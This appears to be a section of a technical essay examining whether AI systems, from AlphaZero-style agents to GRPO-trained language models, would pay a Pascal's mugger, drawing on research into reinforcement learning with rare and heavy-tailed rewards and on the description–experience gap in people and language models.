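This was tested on four choices: an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 against a certain $5, and the same two choices with losses in place of gains. Adding the pattern made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A pattern based on the model's answers about how much it would pay for the gambles also worked. One based on the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect.

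The effect extended beyond gambling. Zhu and colleagues had the model complete sentences about 150 risky activities. When they steered it towards risk, its output described stealing an extra cable-television connection as a relatively minor offence.

The experiment shows that a pattern inside the model has a causal effect on its choices between gambles. But the pattern acts as a single control on willingness to gamble, and the researchers derived it from each gamble's overall appeal, which depends on both the probabilities and the prizes. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the two separately or multiplies them. The model's preferences are also evidence against expected utility. On a triangular diagram of the three probabilities, gambles that an expected-utility maximizer finds equally attractive lie along straight parallel lines. The model's preferences didn't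 fit this prediction or that of cumulative prospect theory, a standard description of how people choose.

Other researchers have fitted utilities to language models' choices, but a good fit would show only that the models choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. The steering results also provide little evidence about very small probabilities, since the smallest chance of a prize in the four test choices was 5%.

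### Which designs could take in the offer

AlphaZero, like the thermostat, cannot receive a mugger's offer, because it takes in only board positions and simulates only legal moves, neither of which can express one. MuZero's internal states can represent anything that helps to predict its rewards, values and moves, but it learns them from the games it plays. To MuZero, a message on an Atari screen promising 10³⁰ points would be an unfamiliar pattern of pixels.

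A value network that takes text as input could process the mugger's offer, and might value it highly if the promises in its training data had usually come true. Its estimate would depend on how closely the offer resembled those promises, and the network would not need to calculate the probability that this particular mugger was honest.

A language model can read the whole offer, explain it, and write that 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ is 10¹⁰. Its design doesn't limit the size of the numbers it can write, because it writes them as text rather than computing them with a value network. A model that writes out its reasoning can do the multiplication there, even if its hidden layers don't multiply probabilities by utilities. Whether the model then pays depends on how training has taught it to continue from that result.

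The design most exposed to Pascal's mugging would be a hybrid that explicitly maximized expected utility. A language model would list each action's possible outcomes, with a probability and a utility for each, and ordinary software would multiply each pair, add the products and choose the action with the largest total. The calculation would include any hypothesis the language model could put into words, and unless the programmers had capped the utilities, a large enough promised payoff could determine the system's choice.

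## How reinforcement learning treats rare, enormous rewards

The objective of reinforcement learning is expected reward, so even a very rare reward counts in proportion to its size. A reward of 10³⁰ points that comes once in 10¹² runs adds 10¹⁸ points to the expected total, so a policy that takes this chance scores far higher than one that earns a million points every time.

But the algorithm learns only from sampled returns, which are the total rewards from runs that took place. A reward that appears in none of those runs can't change the network's weights.

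### What the samples leave out

Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, adjust the policy directly. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, write the gradient of the expected reward *J* as

∇*J* = E[*r*(*z*) × ∇ log π(*z*)]

Here *z* is one complete run, *r*(*z*) is its reward, and π(*z*) is the probability that the policy produces it. The term ∇ log π(*z*) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that run more likely. The algorithm can't average over all possible runs, so it makes *N* of them and averages over those:

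∇*J* ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *r*(*zᵢ*) × ∇ log π(*zᵢ*)

After each run, training pushes the policy towards repeating that run, in proportion to its reward. In practice, developers subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each run's reward, so that runs with below-average rewards become less likely.

If an event has probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 10⁻¹² and a billion runs, that chance is 99.9%. A 50% chance of seeing the event at least once would take about 690 billion runs. In the 5-dollar example, where *p* = 10⁻²⁰, it would take 6.9 × 10¹⁹ runs, or 2.2 million years at a million runs a second.

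The estimate is nevertheless unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over all the ways training could have gone. Out of a thousand trainings of a billion runs each, about 999 contain no windfall, so their estimate of the gamble's value is zero. The remaining one contains a single reward of 10³⁰, so its estimate is 10²¹, a thousand times too high. The average over all thousand trainings is the correct value, 10¹⁸. But a developer who trains a system once will almost certainly get an estimate of zero.

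These figures assume that the agent takes the gamble in every run. If the agent loses reward each time the gamble fails, each failure makes it less likely to gamble again, and so even less likely to find the windfall. People who learn the odds of a gamble by trying it also tend to give its rare outcomes too little weight, partly because they may never see them.

### Learning the St. Petersburg game by playing it

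The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff, but the average payoff in a sample of games is usually modest. Berkes (2016), in *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox*, states William Feller's proven result that the total winnings from *n* games, divided by *n* × log₂ *n*, converge in probability to 1. The average payoff is therefore typically somewhere near log₂ *n*, which is about 20 after a million games and 30 after a billion.

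This is because about *n*/2ᵏ of the *n* games end on flip *k* and pay 2ᵏ each, so each stopping point adds about 1 to the average. Usually, no game lasts until a flip *k* for which 2ᵏ is much larger than *n*. Kern and Wedrich (2013) explain in *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* that the usual law of large numbers can't set a fair price for the game because the expectation is infinite. Feller's law suggests a price that rises with the number of games.

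The average prize remains erratic however many games the player plays. *Asymptotic behavior of the generalized St. Petersburg sum conditioned on its maximum* (2013) cites Anders Martin-Löf's result that, as the number of games *n* increases through the powers of 2, the difference between the average and log₂ *n* settles into a fixed probability distribution instead of shrinking to zero. A run of a million games has about a one-in-nine chance of including a prize of at least 2²⁴ units, which alone adds at least about 17 to the average.

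An agent that learned the value of the game from a million plays would typically put it at around 20 units, which is what the game would be worth if its prizes were capped at 2¹⁹. Raising that estimate to 40 would take a million times as many plays. Limited experience thus acts much like a ceiling on utility that rises slowly as the agent plays more. The agent couldn't tell from its records that the game's mean payoff is infinite, because any finite set of payoffs has a finite average. Chen and Wang (2024) make the same point about financial losses in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*.

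### When the reward does arrive

If the 10³⁰ points do turn up, the plain policy-gradient formula multiplies the update by 10³⁰, which would wipe out everything else the network had learned. Even with smaller prizes, a few lucky runs make the estimate very noisy. For a prize with probability *p*, the typical error in the average over *n* runs, relative to the true value, is about 1/√(*np*), so estimating the value of a one-in-10¹² prize to within 10% takes about 10¹⁴ runs.

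Agents that estimate values have a different problem. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard rule for updating an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (sample − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far each sample moves the estimate. If α is 0.01 and the old estimate is 0, a reward of 10³⁰ raises it to 10²⁸. Each later sample of 0 then reduces the estimate by 1%, and after about 6,400 of them it is below 1. The agent would act fanatically for a few thousand updates, until the estimate had decayed to an ordinary size.

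Developers commonly prevent such shocks by clipping rewards. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) describes two ways to do this: limiting rewards to a fixed range or keeping only their sign. Clipping is meant to stabilize training, but it also changes what the agent learns to pursue. If the agent receives only the sign, a reward of 10³⁰ counts the same as a reward of 1, and a one-in-10¹² chance of it adds 10⁻¹² to the expected total. MuZero's ceiling of about 58,700 points has a similar effect.

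Theorists have also looked for ways to learn from heavy-tailed rewards without permanently distorting the objective. Such rewards take extreme values often enough to make ordinary averages unreliable. Zhuang and Sui assume that the average of |reward|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, which implies that the mean reward is finite too. They then replace the ordinary average with more robust estimates. One splits the samples into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, so a single extreme reward can distort only one block. Another counts any reward above a threshold as zero, and raises the threshold as samples accumulate.

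The error of these estimates shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−ε/(1+ε)), where *n* is the number of samples. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples when ε is 1, and 10¹¹ times as many when ε is 0.1.

The threshold rule would discard a mugger's prize for a very long time, however large the prize. For ε = 1, the rule counts sample number *t* as zero if its square is greater than *u* × *t*/log(1/δ), where *u* is the average squared reward and δ is the acceptable chance of error. If the only reward is a prize *R* with probability *p*, then *u* = *pR*². The *R*² cancels, so the rule discards the prize until *t* reaches log(1/δ)/*p*. For *p* = 10⁻¹² and δ = 0.001, that is about 7 × 10¹² samples, in which the prize would be expected to appear about seven times.

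Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, extend the theory to problems with too many situations to learn about one by one. They use the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, limiting the influence of outliers. Like Zhuang and Sui's guarantees, theirs require a finite mean, so neither set covers the St. Petersburg game or the diverging expectations in de Blanc's theorems.

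Delétang and colleagues weight surprises differently to make agents more or less willing to take risks. Their rule multiplies each update by 2/(1 + e^(−β × surprise)), where the surprise is the sample minus the old estimate. When β is 0, this factor is 1, which gives the standard rule. A positive β gives good surprises more weight than bad ones and makes the agent seek risk, and a negative β does the opposite. With a negative β, the factor falls exponentially as a good surprise grows, so beyond some point larger windfalls change the estimate less. At β = −0.8, the most cautious setting in their experiments with a simple navigation task, the upward update is largest for a surprise of about 1.6 points, and a surprise of 100 points has practically no effect.

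### Why the size of the reward drops out of GRPO

Many developers train language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, report that most current systems for this use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants. The model produces a group of *N* answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage, which takes the place of the reward in the update:

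advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

Now suppose that one answer earns a reward *R* and the other *N* − 1 earn nothing.

1. The group mean is *R*/*N*, so the winning answer is *R*(*N* − 1)/*N* above it and the others are *R*/*N* below it.
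2. The average squared deviation is *R*²(*N* − 1)/*N*², so the standard deviation is *R*√(*N* − 1)/*N*.
3. Dividing the winner's deviation by the standard deviation gives √(*N* − 1).

*R* has cancelled. In a group of eight, the winning answer has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether it earned 1 point or 10³⁰. Each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38. (Some programs divide by *N* − 1 instead of *N* when they calculate the standard deviation. The winner's advantage is then 2.47, which doesn't depend on *R* either.)

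Suppose that in a mugging, refusing earns 0 points and paying loses 5, except that one payment in 10¹² earns *R* points. In a typical group where four answers pay and four refuse, the answers that pay have an advantage of −1 and those that refuse have +1, so the update favours refusal. About once in 2.5 × 10¹¹ such groups, an answer that pays earns *R* and has an advantage of 2.65. That one update is far too small to offset hundreds of billions of updates towards refusal. Expected reward favours paying once *R* exceeds 5 × 10¹² points, but GRPO trains the model to refuse however large *R* is.

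Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that GRPO's rescaling doesn't change the relative weights of rewards within a group. But it does stop a reward in one group from outweighing the losses in others, and a very rare prize must outweigh those losses to justify the gamble.

### How training can squeeze out rare successes

A rare success that doesn't appear in a group can also become less likely as a result of the update. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing any example of a given rare kind of correct answer. Let μ be the probability that an answer is correct, and let τ be the probability that it belongs to the rare kind. The chance of such a miss is

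(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that none of the *N* answers is of the rare kind. The other two terms remove groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since those groups leave the policy unchanged. If half of all answers are correct, one in a thousand is of the rare kind, and the group has eight answers, the result is 0.992 − 0.004 − 0.004 = 0.984. Nearly every group therefore changes the policy without providing any evidence about the rare solutions.

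The risk of such a miss rises and then falls as groups get larger. With the same probabilities, it is 0.499 for groups of two, because half of those groups have no effect. It is 0.968 for groups of 32 and 0.368 for groups of 1,000.

Probabilities add up to 1, so making the sampled correct answers more likely takes probability from other answers, including correct ones that were not in the sampled group. Plyusov and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small share of the correct answers, while the rest became less likely than at the start.

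They then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems, using groups of different sizes. They also tested their method, F-GRPO, which multiplies a group's advantages by the share of wrong answers raised to a power. With an exponent of one half, the multiplier is 0.35 for a group with seven correct answers out of eight and 0.94 for a group with one. The table gives the average results on six mathematics benchmarks.

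| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

GRPO with groups of eight more than tripled the share of problems the model solved in one attempt, but reduced the share it could solve within 256 attempts. Correct solutions that the original model rarely produced also became less likely, with a larger drop for groups of eight than for groups of two or 32. F-GRPO reversed most of the decline without using larger groups.

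In these experiments, a rare correct answer earned the same reward as a common one, so the results are evidence about rarity, not reward size. But a larger reward wouldn't have reinforced a solution that never appeared in a group.

### Training that does chase long shots

Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that sacrifices nearly everything for rare windfalls, if the windfalls turn up in training. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The agent starts with 100 points and chooses what fraction of its total to stake each round. A fair coin toss then either adds 50% of the stake to the total or subtracts 40% of it.

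Staking everything increases the expected total by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player who stakes everything loses about 5% a round. After 100,000 training episodes, the agent played 100 games of 1,000 rounds each, and its final totals had a median of 0.00025 points and a mean of 115. Over a million runs of the same policy, the mean was about 48,000, because a few games ended with enormous totals.

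Baumann and colleagues explain that some training episodes ended in very large gains, so the agent assigned high value to the risky bets that produced them. They then trained another agent, rewarding it for the change in the logarithm of its total. Under that reward, the best stake is a quarter of the total. The second agent finished its 100 games with a median of 5,645 points and a mean of 15,883. Its mean was lower than the first agent's mean over a million games, but it did far better in a typical game.

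This is the best evidence here that ordinary training can make an agent favour long shots, but the long shots in this game are much more likely than the mugger's. A player who stakes everything in each of 1,000 rounds finishes ahead in about one game in 7,000. The expected total is about 1.5 × 10²³ points, and it comes mostly from games with around 714 heads in 1,000 tosses. Fewer than one game in 10⁴² has that many, so the agent can't have learned from one. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, also note that the policy PPO learned was less harmful than staking everything, though it still lost money over time.

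Other researchers give rare successes extra weight on purpose. Ramasubramanian and colleagues developed TailRL, which uses the policy's probability of exceeding each possible reward level. Ordinary training weights improvements in these probabilities equally. TailRL maximizes the average of their logarithms, so it weights an improvement in a probability *p* by 1/*p*.

To apply this to a group of runs, TailRL divides the credit for each reward level equally among the runs that exceed it. Suppose 15 of 16 runs earn 0.5 and one earns 1. All 16 share the credit for levels below 0.5, which gives them about 0.03 each. The best run also gets all the credit for levels from 0.5 to 1, for a total of about 0.53. Before the algorithm subtracts the average, the best run has 17 times the weight of each of the others, although its reward is only twice theirs.

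In one experiment, a language model wrote directions through mazes, and the researchers varied how often it found a shortest path before reinforcement learning began. The weakest starting models succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per maze, only about one group of attempts in 625 would include a success at first. TailRL improved these models, but GRPO did not reliably do so, and neither did RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When the starting models succeeded more often, the three methods gave similar results.

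In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrote computer programs to make them run faster. A program that gave wrong answers earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's attempts were both correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO taught it to copy, which earned an average reward of just under 1. TailRL taught it to take more risks. More of its programs failed, but its average reward reached 2.92. GRPO and RLOO therefore settled on policies with a much lower expected reward than the one TailRL found. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division isn't the only reason that training misses rare rewards.

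TailRL gives rare rewards only limited extra weight. Its theory assumes that rewards are bounded, and with *N* runs, TailRL multiplies the weight of any reward level by at most *N*. In a group of 16 runs, a one-in-10¹² prize would have at most 16 times its ordinary weight, and only if it appeared in one of those runs.

### Rewards the agent has never received

An agent might learn to pursue an enormous reward without ever receiving one. Suppose that in training, promises of 10, 100 and 1,000 points all came true. A network might learn that the reward equals the number in the promise, and so assign a value of 10³⁰ to a promise of 10³⁰ points. It might also learn from ordinary gambles to multiply stated probabilities by stated prizes. The limits on sampling wouldn't matter then, because the agent would have learned a general rule from common events. Clipping could still prevent this if it reduced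 all the larger rewards in training to the same value.

Networks don't always generalize well from common cases to rare ones. In *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a simulated playroom to lift whichever of three objects an instruction named. The objects were drawn from a set of 50, and on each draw the most common was 125,000 times as likely to appear as the rarest. An agent that scored almost perfectly on the training mixture acted correctly less than 60% of the time with the ten rarest objects. This shows that a high average score can hide poor performance in rare situations. The experiment doesn't test whether agents extrapolate to larger prizes, because every object carried the same reward.

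There is more reason to expect a general rule from meta-training, in which a network with a memory practises on many related tasks until it can adapt to new ones. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain that ordinary meta-training ideally produces an agent that acts as if it maximizes expected reward. Such an agent would pay the mugger if it applied the same rule to the mugger's offer.

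Grau-Moya and colleagues tested how closely real agents approach this ideal. Each agent chose one of two urns, each holding ten marbles, and drew a marble from it. A green marble earned 1 point, a red one cost 1 point, and a white one earned nothing. In the tests, one urn held only white marbles and the other held one of 66 possible mixtures. An agent that maximizes expected reward picks the mixed urn whenever that urn has more green marbles than red.

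Agents learned to avoid risk when Grau-Moya and colleagues biased the draws during training against what the agents valued, and to seek risk when the draws were biased in the agents' favor. With fair draws, the agents that could see the contents of both urns made nearly risk-neutral choices. The researchers suggest that the remaining deviation may come from noise in the training updates or from the known tendency of reinforcement learning to overestimate values.

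This error appeared in an easy case, where every marble was visible, every nonzero probability was at least one in ten, and rewards were at most 1 point. If the mugger had a 10⁻²⁰ chance of keeping his promise, an agent that treated that chance as 10⁻⁶ would overvalue his offer by a factor of 10¹⁴, and an agent that rounded it to zero would ignore him however much he promised.

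## Decisions from description and from experience, in people and in language models

A reinforcement-learning agent learns about a gamble by taking it. People often learn about risks this way too, and they then treat rare outcomes quite differently than when someone tells them the odds. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. If trained networks resemble people who learn from experience, they should give remote chances too little weight, which would make them hard to mug. Researchers can test part of this idea on language models by giving them either the odds of a gamble or a list of its past results.

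### Stated odds and sampled odds

In most experiments on risky choice, researchers tell people the odds, and people tend to choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes this by multiplying the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The weight for a rare event is larger than its probability, which helps to explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

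In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The others saw two buttons, and each press showed one random outcome from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one gamble to play for real money. In the table, any remaining probability is the chance of getting nothing, and the first gamble in each row has the higher expected value.

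| Higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the higher, stated odds | Chose the higher, sampled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

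The choice in the last row is the closest to Pascal's mugging. Nearly two thirds of the students who read the odds took the long shot, but only 12% of those who sampled did. Sampling also doubled the share who risked losing 32 to avoid a certain loss of 3, from 36% to 72%, so it didn't simply make people cautious. In both cases, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event were less likely than it was.

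Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this gap can lead parents and doctors to disagree about vaccination. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a common vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure.

The average gap in these six problems, 36 percentage points, was unusually large. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports that the average gap in that analysis was 18.7 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both options were risky. For events with a probability of 5% or less, it was 13.3 points.

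### Small samples and recent outcomes

The simplest explanation is that people stop sampling too soon. The median student in the 2004 experiment pressed the buttons 15 times in all, about seven for each gamble. Eighteen of the 25 students who sampled in the problem with a 10% chance of 32 never saw the 32. They had seen one button pay 3 every time and the other pay nothing, so they had good reason to choose the 3.

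Across the six problems, 78% of these students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the rare event was a prize, 23% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble that offered it, compared with 58% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

Small samples contain too few rare events more often than too many. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize. About 285 of them see the prize exactly twice, which is the right proportion, while 323 see it more often and 392 see it once or never. The average over all 1,000 people is still correct, as is the average over many training runs in reinforcement learning.

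In the studies that Wulff and colleagues combined, people who could stop whenever they liked made a median of 20 draws. In 36% of their choices, they had not seen every possible outcome. People may stop early because small samples make the decision look easy. The typical difference between the two options' average payoffs was about 40% in the samples people saw, but 19% in the gambles people read about.

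Recent outcomes also seem to influence choices more than earlier ones. In the 2004 experiment, the average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Giving more weight to recent draws reduces the influence of rare events even in a long sample, because rare events are seldom among the latest draws.

A learning rule with a fixed rate, like the one used to update value estimates in reinforcement learning, produces the same effect. At a rate of 0.1, the latest outcome has a weight of 10%, and the outcome ten draws earlier has about 3.5%. Limited memory could have a similar effect, since people may forget what they saw first.

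Neither the learning rule nor limited memory fits the full set of studies. Wulff and colleagues found a recency effect when people decided for themselves when to stop, but none when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. The learning rule predicts the same effect in both cases. Limited memory predicts a stronger effect with fixed samples, because those were usually longer. Perhaps people who control their own sampling stop once the latest outcomes have convinced them, so their choice agrees with those outcomes. Wulff and colleagues consider this possible but not established.

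### What remains when the samples are accurate

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error accounts for the gap between decisions from description and decisions from experience, so the latter don't need a separate theory. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error doesn't fully explain why people underweight rare events.

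If sampling error were the only cause, the gap would disappear whenever people's samples matched the true odds. Researchers have tried to make them match, for example by requiring 100 draws or controlling which outcomes appear. Wulff and colleagues found that an average gap of 14.8 points remained in these studies, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1 points, though some of the methods only reduced sampling error. Among people who sampled freely and happened to see nearly the right proportions, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

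A remaining gap might mean only that people exaggerate rare events less after experience, not that they neglect them. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, tested this with virtual urns of 20 balls. One group read what each urn contained, while the other had to draw every ball from both urns before choosing. The researchers had already measured how much each person valued different sums of money, so they could separate the weight a person gave to a probability from the value of the prize.

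The people who read the contents tended to overweight a 5% chance. Those who had drawn every ball showed no clear tendency to overweight or underweight a 5% chance, and only weak signs of underweighting a 10% chance. Aydogan and Gao conclude that complete sampling weakens the usual overweighting of rare events but does not reverse it.

They also point out that averaging over a group can mislead. Suppose everyone draws five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, and half the group never sees the prize while the other half sees it once. Each person has then seen the prize in either 0% or 20% of their draws. If the weight people give a chance rises quickly at first and then more slowly, the average of their weights for 0% and 20% is lower than the weight each of them would give to 10%. The group therefore seems to give the prize less weight than if everyone had seen it in 10% of their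 draws, even though each person applies the same weighting rule to the proportion they saw.

Other evidence suggests that the gap isn't only about rare events. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, offered people a choice between 20 points for certain and an even chance of 40 points or nothing, and the same choice with losses. People gambled more for gains than for losses when they learned the results by opening coloured doors, but not when they read the odds. The gamble's two outcomes were equally likely, so neglect of rare events can't explain the difference.

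People may also store described and experienced probabilities differently. In Nie, Hu and colleagues' *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024), people who had sampled a gamble estimated its odds more accurately when they gave a number of times rather than a percentage. People who had read the odds were more accurate with percentages when the probabilities were medium or large.

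### From people to trained policies

A policy that learns from sampled returns is much like a student with two buttons, so by analogy it should neglect rare events. Hertwig and colleagues extend the comparison to bumblebees, which can't read a description of a gamble and so choose only from experience. In a 1991 study they cite, bees behaved as if rare amounts of food were rarer than they were.

The analogy is strongest for sampling error, which affects any learner that learns the odds from a limited number of trials. It is weaker for the rest of the gap between description and experience, which may depend on how people remember numbers or decide when to stop sampling.

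The amount of experience also differs greatly. A student who presses seven times learns almost nothing about events much rarer than one in ten, but a policy trained on a billion runs will meet a one-in-a-million event about a thousand times. The analogy therefore predicts that a policy will neglect only events that are rare compared with its amount of training, such as one with the mugger's chance of 10⁻²⁰.

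### A hundred rounds with two small models

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave language models and 110 people the same repeated choices. Each participant chose between options A and B for 100 rounds without knowing the odds. After every round, they saw what both options had paid. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model played in two formats, an ordinary chat and a series of prompts that repeated the full record of earlier rounds. The table gives the range across the two models and two formats.

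| Option A | Option B | Models choosing B | People choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for certain | 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of −10 | 74–90% | 71% |
| 0 for certain | 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of +10 | 14–49% | 28% |
| Even chance of 6 or 0 | Even chance of 8 or 0, paying in the same rounds as A | 59–96% | 91% |
| Even chance of 6 or 0 | Even chance of 9 or 0, paying when A does not | 50–61% | 65% |

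The second task is like a very mild Pascal's mugging. Option B usually loses 1 point and occasionally gains 10, for an average gain of 0.1. People and models both chose it less than half the time, though GPT-4o mini came very close to half in the chat format. In the first task, where the rare event is a large loss, people and models usually chose the gamble despite its average loss of 0.1 points a round. In both tasks, then, they acted as if they underweighted the rare event.

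Never having seen the event can't explain why they did so. With feedback on both options, a 10% event appears about ten times in 100 rounds, and the chance that it never appears is less than 1 in 30,000.

The models' choices mostly followed the latest result. A rule that picks whichever option gave more points in the previous round matched between 78% and 91% of their choices, depending on the model and format, but only 67% of people's. After the gamble gave 10 points, the models were very likely to choose it in the next round. By the round after that, they had mostly gone back to avoiding it.

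People's choices showed two patterns that the models' choices did not. First, they were least sensitive to a rare event three rounds after it happened, then gradually became more sensitive to it again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to a search for patterns, in which people come to feel that another rare event is due. Second, people were more likely to change their choice after a surprise, even if that meant moving to the option that had just done badly. In the first task, people who had chosen the safe option switched to the gamble 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10 points, and 48% of the time after seeing it gain 1.

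When a prompt repeated the full record, a model could have calculated each option's average payoff. Gemini chose the better option 96% of the time in the third task when it had this record, but otherwise the models showed little sign of averaging. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that training on next-word prediction may be responsible, since the latest sentences of a conversation are usually the most relevant to what comes next. They did not test this explanation.

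Both models are old, released in 2024, and were chosen partly because they were cheap. They had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any arithmetic. The results show how models of that generation respond without written reasoning, but they are very weak evidence of what a current model would do after reasoning about the same record.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

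The more recent *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people. The models included the reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and the conversational models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat. All are now at least a year old, but much more advanced than the two Horowitz and Plonsky used.

The study had three basic pairs of gambles:

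- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

Each pair also had a version with losses. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation. Each model answered all 324 resulting questions ten times.

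Ge and colleagues then compared the models with an imaginary agent that always chooses the higher expected payoff. They calculated the correlation between each model's choices and that agent's across the questions, where 1 means the two followed exactly the same pattern. The leading companies' reasoning models scored between 0.86 and 1, and their conversational models scored below 0.5. People scored 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the higher expected payoff.

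The same three reasoning models gave similar answers whether they saw the odds or a list of past results. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed very little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more. When the conversational models saw past results instead of the odds, their choices moved sharply away from expected payoff and towards the human pattern. They were also much more sensitive than the reasoning models to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses.

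Writing out reasoning doesn't by itself remove the gap. Most of the smaller reasoning models with downloadable weights also shifted sharply between the two formats, although they stayed closer to expected payoff than their conversational counterparts. Some of the shift may come from chance in the lists. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning shows no wins in a list of 20 results about 12% of the time, and a model that averaged such a list perfectly would then prefer the other option. Many models came closer to maximizing expected payoff when the list had 100 results.

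The two groups seem to differ because of training in mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a version of the same size trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found the same contrast between the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B.

Olmo's developers also released copies saved at different stages of training, which help to show where the difference arises. After the first stage, training to imitate worked examples, the reasoning version's choices between stated gambles already fit a simple formula almost perfectly. Later training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers had no systematic effect on these choices. The conversational version started from the reasoning version's first-stage weights and became less consistent after training on its own examples. This suggests that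 examples can teach a model to track expected payoff, and that further examples can weaken this tendency. But with lists of past results, the reasoning version was much less consistent after the first stage than after the later ones, so the later training may have helped.

### Why the fitted curves don't predict a response to the mugger

Ge and colleagues tested no probability below 10%, so applying the formulas they fitted to the choices to smaller probabilities would be extrapolation. In these formulas, a prize *x* has a value of *x* to the power σ, and a very small probability *p* has a weight of about *p* to the power γ. For stated odds, GPT-5.1 had a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, and people had almost the same, 0.87 and 0.79.

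Suppose a mugger offers a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a prize worth 10³⁰ times his price. With the human exponents, the offer is worth 10^(0.87 × 30) × 10^(−0.79 × 20), or about 10¹⁰ times the value of keeping the money. The formula predicts that people would pay, but most would refuse.

Another version of the formula, with a σ of 0.04 and a γ of 0.13, fits the same human choices about equally well. On this version, the offer is worth only about 0.04 times as much as keeping the money, so people would refuse. We can't tell from choices between three pairs of ordinary gambles which version to trust at a probability of 10⁻²⁰. GPT-5.1's fitted values also imply that it would pay, but they are no more reliable at that probability.

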